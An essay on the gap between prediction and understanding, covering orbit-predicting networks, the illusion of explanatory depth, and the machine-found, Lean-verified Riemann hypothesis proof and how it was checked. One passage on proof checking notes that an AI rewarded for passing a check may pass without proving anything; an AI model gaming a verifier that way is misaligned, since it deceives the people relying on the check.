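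An experienced physicist hardly needs the formula for the simpler questions. She knows that faster or heavier particles have shorter wavelengths, so their stripes will be closer together. She also expects the stripes to vanish if anything in the apparatus records which slit each electron used.

Heisenberg's paper contains a famous example of this reasoning. Locating an electron with a microscope requires shining light on it. Light of a shorter wavelength gives a sharper position but kicks the electron harder, which makes its momentum less certain. The product of the two uncertainties is roughly *h*, however good the microscope is. Many physicists now consider the picture partly misleading, because it suggests that the electron had an exact position and momentum before the light disturbed it. But it leads people to correct predictions about many experiments, as the ideal gas does.

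Experienced physicists' working grasp of a theory can fail in unfamiliar cases, and they can extend it when it does. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for new quantum experiments. The search found one that produced far more entanglement, a link between the properties of separate particles, than the researchers expected. They then worked out the principle behind it, a new way to generate entanglement.

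In a 1964 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics. He was talking mainly about intuition, since he warned his audience not to keep asking "But how can it be like that?" and blamed the question on a wish to see nature in terms of something familiar. He can't have meant that nobody could predict with quantum mechanics, because he was about to share a Nobel Prize for a theory of electrons and light that made extraordinarily accurate predictions. He probably didn't mean that nobody had a working grasp of it either, because physicists were using his own diagrams to see which processes mattered before they calculated anything.

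His remark also applies to interpretation. Physicists still disagree about what the mathematics describes. Some think a measurement really changes the state of a particle, some that every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, and some that the theory only describes what observers should expect. The main interpretations predict the same results for almost every experiment that anyone can perform, so more accurate predictions haven't settled the disagreement. A physicist can have an excellent working grasp of quantum mechanics without having decided which interpretation is right.

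### A network that could predict orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very well. Later that century, Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else, including how apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

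The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of symbols. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion symbols.

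The network predicted very well, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, it scored above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means they adapted it to a new task by training it further on a few examples. They reasoned that people who know Newton's laws can draw the right conclusions from very little new information. In one test, they gave the network the gravitational force on each planet of our solar system at 1% of the points along its orbit, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

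In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. A second program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, and it returned five different formulas:

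| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance, so they imply that a star pulls equally hard on a planet at any distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

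They also ran a more general test, fine-tuning a separate copy of the network on each of 100 small made-up tasks whose answers depended in a simple way on the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state, so the problem extended beyond force.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without learning the underlying state. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The network had recovered enough of the board to choose legal moves. Similarly, a network doesn't need to model forces to continue an ellipse.

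The orbit experiment is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a grasp of the mechanism, but weaker evidence about what this network contained. A fine-tuning test measures how a network behaves on a new task, and some trace of the forces might exist inside it without affecting the result. The comparison also favored the simple method, which received the planets' masses directly. The network could infer almost nothing about a planet's mass from its path, because heavy and light planets follow the same orbit. In the larger test, the researchers reduced this problem by giving the network two force readings from every system on which they tested it, but it still failed, even though it only had to work out the distance.

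They also had to decide in advance which theory to look for. If the network had used an unfamiliar but correct theory of motion, the test would have shown only that it wasn't using Newton's. It seems unlikely that the network used such a theory, because the formulas vary so much from sample to sample.

In a much smaller test, three general language models from mid-2025 also mostly failed to work out the forces. They were given 10 of the 450 values for each solar system and were not told that the numbers were forces. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about current ones.

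In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified part of what went wrong. The original network received positions as arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as numbers and added small random errors during training so that its own mistakes wouldn't build up.

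They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, but the force less accurately, at about 0.9. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999, but the ellipse less accurately. Two positions are enough to determine a planet's location and velocity, which is all that Newton's law requires, but too few to fit an ellipse directly.

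So a transformer can learn something close to Newton's law under the right conditions. However, the network that was given 100 positions predicted the orbits better, because the longer record made it less sensitive to random errors. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy on orbits would have picked this Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Newtonian one would do better in situations unlike its training, but they describe this as speculation. Their method could find force inside the network because they already had the concept from Newton and knew to look for it.

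### When people think they understand

People overestimate their understanding in a fairly predictable way. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 things such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They also rated their understanding again.

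Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later researchers have found the same illusion in children and experts.

Some of the fall in ratings may be statistical. A person whose first rating is unusually high, partly by chance, will tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises this point about the related Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their abilities, and says that researchers still debate how much of that effect is statistical. Chance alone would not explain why Rozenblit and Keil found a larger illusion for zips than for capital cities. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining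 one thing also exposed the illusion about unrelated things, so explaining how a zip works may make people more modest in general rather than show them a particular gap in what they know about zips.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a wireless speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. Explainer videos may have a similar effect. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who understand what they can observe wrongly assume that they also understand the mechanism behind it. The visitor with the drawing of the tides makes this mistake when he expects to know the time of high water.

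*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists share the illusion, even though experiments correct them. In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* that AI could make it worse, leaving scientists producing more but understanding less. Scientists who rely on an accurate AI tool may believe that they understand a subject better than they do. They may also believe that they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test, or treat the tool as neutral although its data and design reflect people's choices.

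This was an argument rather than an experiment, and evidence about how well people understand zips doesn't show how much scientists will overestimate their grasp of a protein model. But the proposed mechanism is plausible. People tend to think they know what they can easily look up, and an AI system that answers immediately in fluent sentences makes almost everything easy to look up.

Scientists can give incomplete explanations without being under an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that scientific explanations are always incomplete because any event has so many causes. He thinks scientists avoid the illusion if they treat every explanation as provisional and try to refute it. They can do this by writing down what they expect before they see the data, or by turning a vague account into a formal model that could fail.

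### Tests that tell them apart

Barman and colleagues propose a way to measure scientific understanding in people and machines with the same questions. They judge understanding by what someone can do, regardless of what it feels like or what goes on inside. Teachers already do this when they set an exam. The proposed test has three levels:

- *What-questions* ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
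- *Why-questions* ask for an explanation, such as why one patient recovered and another didn't.
- *What-if questions* ask how things would differ in other circumstances.

The score would depend on the number of correct answers, and some questions could count for more than others. Barman and colleagues proposed this benchmark but did not build it.

One of their examples is a weight bouncing on a spring. The time *T* for one bounce is 2π√(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the mass and *k* is the stiffness of the spring. A student who has the formula can calculate *T* for any mass and stiffness. An examiner could test whether she has a working grasp by asking what happens if somebody cuts the spring in half and hangs the same weight from one piece. She can't work out the new *k* from the formula alone. But each coil stretches as much as before under the same weight, and there are half as many coils, so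 the shorter spring is twice as stiff. The weight will bounce faster, and *T* will fall by a factor of √2, to about 71% of what it was.

An examiner could also plant an error by handing out the formula upside down, as 2π√(*k*/*m*). A student who only substitutes numbers will get wrong answers without noticing, but one with a working grasp will object that the formula makes a heavier weight bounce faster, which can't be right. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) includes a similar ability in its definition of understanding, which requires people to be able to explain claims, challenge them and reject them when necessary.

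| Task | Fuzzy understanding | Predictive reproduction | Working grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe roughly what the weight does | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Give *T* for a listed mass and stiffness | No | Yes | With the formula |
| Say what a stiffer spring does, without calculating | By luck | Not reliably | Yes |
| Say what happens if someone cuts the spring | By luck | Not from the formula alone | Usually |
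| Notice that the formula is upside down | No | Only by comparing with real springs | Usually |

These tests have weaknesses. A student who has seen the cut spring before can remember the answer, so examiners need new questions. Barman and colleagues also recommend keeping the answers off the internet. It is also unclear how many correct answers are enough. For theories at the edge of science, perhaps nobody knows the right answers yet.

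De Regt and Dieks's criterion is hard to apply to machines, because it requires foresight without exact calculation and everything a computer does is calculation. Barman and colleagues avoid this problem by asking what-if questions instead. But a good enough simulation of springs could answer all of them, including the one about cutting, by calculating how the coils move in each case. It would then be hard to say whether the machine had a working grasp or only predictive reproduction over a very wide range. The distinction is clearer for a person, because we can take away her computer and see what she still expects.

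Krenn and colleagues suggested testing whether an AI system understands by having it teach a student. The system passes if a referee can't tell its explanations from the student's. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher may have a bad student, and that teacher and student might be equally wrong. They would rather test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately. Testing the student this way also directly measures whether people have learned something from the machine.

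### Is prediction the only honest test?

There is a good case for judging understanding by prediction. People can feel they understand something when they don't, as the experiment with zips shows, and they can memorise or invent explanations. But a prediction can turn out wrong however confident or eloquent the person who made it. The philosopher Carl Hempel considered understanding a subjective by-product of science and of no interest to philosophy. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) gives it a much larger role, and holds that to understand a phenomenon is to be able to use a theory to make predictions about it.

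Krenn and colleagues make the opposite case with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. They say scientists would not be satisfied with it, because they would also want to grasp how the predictions arose. Many real devices have been small-scale oracles. Shalyt and colleagues mention the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek machine that predicted eclipses although nobody at the time knew about gravity.

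Philosophers often use a flagpole to illustrate the difference between predicting and explaining. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole's shadow is as long as the pole is tall. Anyone who measures the shadow can therefore work out the pole's height, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. De Regt accepts that in some contexts it might, which his reviewer regards as a counterintuitive consequence of his view.

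A defender of prediction can give a better answer by asking about interventions. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but erasing part of the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's height. Someone who knows only that the two lengths match can't say which change will affect the other. So predicting the effects of interventions can reveal much of what others call explanation, and much more than predicting what happens when nobody interferes, as the orbit network did.

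The oracle could answer questions about interventions too. But its owner would have to put every question to it, and without it she might foresee nothing. She would be like the clerk, but with a much better table. She would also get little help in deciding what to ask. Shalyt and colleagues cite the philosopher Mario Bunge's complaint that a theory relating only inputs to outputs has no "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. When Newton's theory failed to account for Mercury's orbit, physicists could ask which of its assumptions was at fault. The owner of a black box that fails can retrain it, but she has no such assumptions to examine.

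Shalyt and colleagues also consider whether waiting for humans to understand machine discoveries would only slow science down. For some purposes it probably would. A patient who needs a drug cares whether it works, and a long record of success may be a better reason to take it than an explanation of how it works.

Prediction is therefore the best test we have of a working grasp, provided the cases are new, some of them involve interventions, and the person works out the answers herself. Repeated failure on such cases is close to decisive evidence that she lacks a working grasp, while success is weaker evidence that she has one, since she may have met the question before. But the test doesn't cover everything people want from understanding. For example, it gives no way to choose between interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict the same results. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards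 Ideal Understanding*, argue that even an ideal understanding need not include the ability to make novel predictions.

In mathematics, there may be no experimental result to predict. Once a computer has checked a proof, no future observation will show that the theorem was false, but mathematicians can still ask why it is true. They can test an answer only by seeing whether it helps them guess the next theorem, adapt the proof to a related problem, or find the step that would fail without one of the assumptions.

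## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Computers confirmed within about a day that the proof was correct, but nobody could yet explain why the theorem was true.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, whose only divisors are 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates how many there are below any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many, an error of about one in a million. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

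### A line of zeros

Riemann studied the primes through the *zeta function*:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When *s* is 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had shown that the same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, because every whole number breaks down into primes in exactly one way. The sum has a finite value only when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. We can think of a complex number *a* + *bi* as a point on a map, with the real part *a* as its east-west position and *b* as its north-south position.

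The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many nontrivial zeros, the first near ½ + 14.13*i*. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly ½, which would put them all on a single north-south line. Each of these zeros adds a wave to the error in Gauss's formula, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce errors of roughly *x*^0.6, which at *x* = 10²⁰ is a hundred times larger than *x*^0.5.

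Mathematicians already had a great deal of numerical evidence for the hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions an online database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros, all on the line. Number theorists have learned to distrust such evidence, though it would settle the matter in most sciences. Gauss's formula gives too many primes for every large *x* that anyone has checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too few for infinitely many *x*. The first such *x* is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large to check by counting primes.

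### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, in 175,187 files. The proof also covers the *generalised Riemann hypothesis* for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for instance, how many primes end in 7. The code came with a four-page announcement but no paper setting out the argument. Alpöge had steered the search towards a promising kind of argument, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

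Alpöge said the paper was missing because it was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he called that number a joke. The text is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge wrote that he had let the proof grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that he expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

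People did work out the outline quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide with links into the code, divides the argument into three stages. The first proves an upper bound on certain running totals over the primes. In arbitrarily late stretches of the number line, such as from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰, a suitable combination of these totals never exceeds its expected value by much more than *x*^0.5. The second stage uses calculus to show that a zero with a real part above ½ would eventually make the combination exceed that bound, so no such zero exists. The last stage uses the fact that nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is ½, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

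Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. The proof uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For *x* = 10²⁰, a chain would have around ten billion lifts, which the proof has to handle by general reasoning. A reader who has followed this outline has a fuzzy understanding of the proof. She could explain the plan to a friend, but couldn't tell whether a particular chain of theta lifts would give the ceiling.

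### How a computer checks a proof

The proofs people write for one another skip many steps. A textbook shows that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and their sum as (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*). A *formal proof* uses only axioms and fixed rules of inference, and skips no step (Naru News, *What is a formal proof*, 2026). So it must also justify swapping a *k* and an *m*, by citing the rules that let us add numbers in any order and grouping.

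A program called the *kernel* checks each step of a Lean proof against the rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks one. This check requires no understanding of what a number is. Lean also contains much larger tools that help people and AI systems write proofs. Those tools may have bugs, but the kernel still has to check whatever they produce. It applies the same rules whether a step came from deep insight or from many random attempts.

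This works well when the author is honest. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, also covers proofs written to trick the checker, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. An AI system that is rewarded for passing a check may find a way to pass it without proving anything. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the blog of the Xena Project, a group of mathematicians who use Lean, listed four questions to ask about such proofs (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for the Riemann proof on 21 November.

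| Question | What could go wrong | How people answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem? | The code proves something else | Experts read the statement |
| Does the code compile? | It contains gaps or errors | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | The code redefines a symbol | Two programs compared the statements |
| Is the proof valid? | A bug makes the kernel accept a bad step | Several independent kernels checked it |

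To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and using only Mathlib, Lean's standard library. The comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved this statement under the same definitions.

The last question matters because Lean's kernel is a program, and people had found a bug in 2026 that could have made it accept a false proof. So the volunteers used other kernels, which different people had written in different programming languages. A false proof could pass all of them only if they shared a flaw. Two of these kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent.

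Sutherland (2026) logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. One independent kernel, nanoda, checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. He also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step rests on an added assumption. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it couldn't handle one type of definition in the proof, but a newer version accepted the proof.

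Sutherland published the files and commands he used for his checks, and other people reproduced the result on their own machines. This matters because he ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which might seem circular for a proof that Claude helped to find.

### What people still had to read

No program can answer the first question, because the theorem mathematicians have in mind isn't in the computer. The Xena post gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to state Fermat's last theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

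In words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing each condition. Without the condition excluding negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample.

The condition that *s* is not 1 makes no difference, but only because of the value Mathlib's construction happens to assign to ζ(1). Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's value for ζ(1) is about −0.977. If it had been 0, then 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The first version that David Loeffler, one of the construction's designers, announced did not exclude 1, and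 two colleagues pointed out the danger.

All five theorems in the release, including the generalised hypothesis, take about twenty lines to state. A number theorist who knows Lean can read them in an afternoon, and experts had examined the definition of the zeta function long before Alpöge used it. Humans therefore had unusually little to check.

It can be much larger. The company Axiom recently announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem whose human proof had a gap for twenty years. According to the Xena post, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the exceptional groups, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. This is reasonable up to a point. If someone had defined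 one exceptional group wrongly, the theorem's list of groups would probably be incomplete, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. But the proof would not reveal an error that made the statement too easy to prove.

To accept the Riemann proof, people had to trust only twenty lines that they could read, Mathlib's definitions, the axioms, and the agreement of several independent programs. They didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. Few machine-discovered models can be checked this way, because most of them make claims about the world, which deduction alone cannot establish.

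### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A person reading the original code at five seconds a line, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 12 years to finish. Volunteers immediately started looking for ways to shorten it. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), they first tried to delete everything that the final theorems didn't use. This removed at most 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools it needed, including many established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib.

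On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite of the proof. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Reading it at five seconds a line would take under three weeks of working days. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted the compact edition and that its five theorems are stated exactly as in the original.

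The length of a first proof is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, so the 17 million lines didn't show that the theorem was beyond human reach. The proof was long partly because the mathematics was difficult, but also because Mathlib had gaps and the author wasn't trying to be brief. The attempt at trimming failed because almost every line was in use, and the proof became shorter only when someone found more direct ways to reach the same results.

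The rewriting is weaker evidence that people will be able to understand the proof. Sernau's team also released a readable edition, with explanations and a guide to the files. That edition has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the one intended to be short, which fits the earlier point that a shorter proof isn't always easier to understand. Both editions rely on Mathlib, which by Jay's comparison contains roughly 2.5 million lines. A reader who already knows that mathematics can skip it, but few people know all of it. This proof shrank by a factor of more than 200, but others may not.

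Page counts are even less reliable. Jay used the ratio of code to pages in Alpöge's original announcement to estimate that the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With the corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate means much, because a line of the compact code covers more of the proof than a line of the original.

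### Explaining all but the hardest step

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, published a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the announcement, and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with help from three AI systems and tried to use the language of classical number theory. In the guide, he deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright.

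A shorter account, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), followed on 2 December. It builds on Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's simplification. Holtz derives the hypothesis from a sum over certain primes, examining this sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. These widely spaced samples are enough to reveal any zero to the right of the critical line. But she says she doesn't derive one arithmetic bound that the argument needs.

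Both accounts explain how to get from a bound on primes to the position of the zeros, a step that the online guide says uses well-understood methods. Neither fully proves the bound, which is where the new and difficult ideas are. Mathematicians are still working on it. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

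Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on the day Alpöge's proof appeared, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalised hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. Number theorists could read the argument but were reluctant to accept it before further scrutiny, since an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. They could already rely on the Lean proof, although they could not yet read it.

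### When the checked proof isn't the written one

A Lean check does not certify the written explanation that comes with it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One of their examples is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof to turn into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, although the expression equals 1 there. But the chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

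They found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time, and released it as a written paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper bounds the solution of a simpler equation in terms of the function *F* that it starts from. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control the first *m* derivatives of the solution, which measure how sharply it varies. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it uses *m* + 5 derivatives and so requires more information about *F*. The code also sums a different infinite series to reach that result.

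The code and the paper also differ on the pressure in the fluid. They prove different bounds by different arguments, and neither bound simply follows from the other. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper still needs the usual review because nobody has checked the argument that people will read.

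Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is in general harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code. The researchers did so themselves, and a chatbot found the same discrepancy in the derivatives in under four minutes.

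Other results have the same problem in a simpler form. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 results came with Lean code. The Xena post estimates that for 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, comes with code that proves only a corollary.

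The same caution applies to explanations of the Riemann proof. The Lean check guarantees that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not that Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are true as he worded them, or that Holtz's missing bound holds in the form she needs. A mathematician could spend a year learning a readable argument that contains a mistake. The online guide reduces this risk by linking each component to the lines of code that prove it. A separate Lean check done for the guide also confirmed that the ceiling on the prime totals implies the Riemann hypothesis, so at least that part of the explanation matches a verified result.

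### An older objection

Mathematicians had a smaller version of this argument fifty years earlier. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer. They supposed that some maps needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of well over a thousand. Then they showed that each arrangement on the list could be replaced with something simpler, leaving a smaller map that still needed five colours, which contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest. The computer checked the arrangements one by one, which would have taken a person far too long.

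The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read through it and check it as a whole. Mathematicians had to rely on the result of a machine's run, which is the kind of evidence a physicist gets from an experiment, so accepting the theorem meant changing what counted as a proof.

Proof checkers have since removed part of this worry. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem, so people could trust a general-purpose kernel that had been tested on many other problems instead of a program written specially for this one. But the formal proof was no easier for a person to read through and check, and in the decades after 1976 nobody found a proof that a person could comfortably check by hand. Some theorems may have no short proof, so some machine proofs may never shrink as the Riemann proof did.

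An important difference is that some of the main ideas in the Riemann proof came from Claude, and at first nobody could explain them. Appel and Haken devised their strategy themselves and understood why it would work if the computer completed its list. They lacked only the details of the individual cases, which few people thought would be interesting.

### What a proof is for

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians should not regard the Riemann hypothesis as solved. Their paper *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a *logical* proof, which is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check, from an *intelligible* proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use in further work. The two used to go together, because no one could have written a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. Now that AI systems can produce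 logical proofs that aren't intelligible, De Toffoli and Duede say that a genuine proof must be both. They made this case after the Navier–Stokes announcement, arguing that OpenAI had supplied an answer rather than a solution.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they apply it to the newer result and add that a proof gives its reader a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word, because in principle she can check it all herself. They don't dismiss formal checking, and they point out that an argument can be intelligible but incomplete. In the 1970s and 1980s, William Thurston's brilliant but incomplete proofs in geometry may have discouraged others from working on the same problems, because it was unclear what remained to be done.

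The argument about trust seems to me weaker than the one about ideas, and it may even favour the Lean proof.

A mathematician who relies on the classification of finite simple groups has to trust a hundred authors for most of it. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun con-leche on the whole Riemann proof in a few minutes. They still have to trust the program and its hardware, but they don't have to take another person's word for the proof.

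Such a proof is still useful to mathematics. Many results assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and those results became unconditional on 20 November. One of them is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. The test establishes that a number *n* is prime by running a short calculation for every whole number up to 2(ln *n*)², which is enough only if the generalised hypothesis holds. For a number of 100 digits, that means about 106,000 calculations. Programmers can now rely on the test without knowing anything about theta lifts, just as mathematicians can use other theorems without studying their proofs.

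De Toffoli and Duede's claim that mathematicians want ideas is better supported. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine that the real question in mathematics is "why?", and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Kevin Buzzard, who works on Lean and supports formal proof, also said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

A proof that people can survey may not answer that question either. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses a recent counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. Anyone can verify the counterexample with a brief calculation, so it met Tymoczko's standard from the first day. But a general map of that size has 360 adjustable coefficients, and 1,329 quantities must all equal zero at once. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that anyone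 could have found the counterexample by brute force, and he had to rebuild it from simpler polynomials to understand where it came from. Even then, one step lacked a satisfying geometric explanation.

The other side counts the check as proof and treats understanding as later work. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge on a correct proof and looked forward to an explanation. In August, three months before the announcement, Tao had warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no one understood well enough to explain. He describes solving a problem as a series of stages. Someone finds a proof, checks it and writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, absorbing it into their own work. Finally, the result enters the textbooks with what Tao calls its "right proof rather than its first proof".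 He considers this last stage the most valuable and the slowest.

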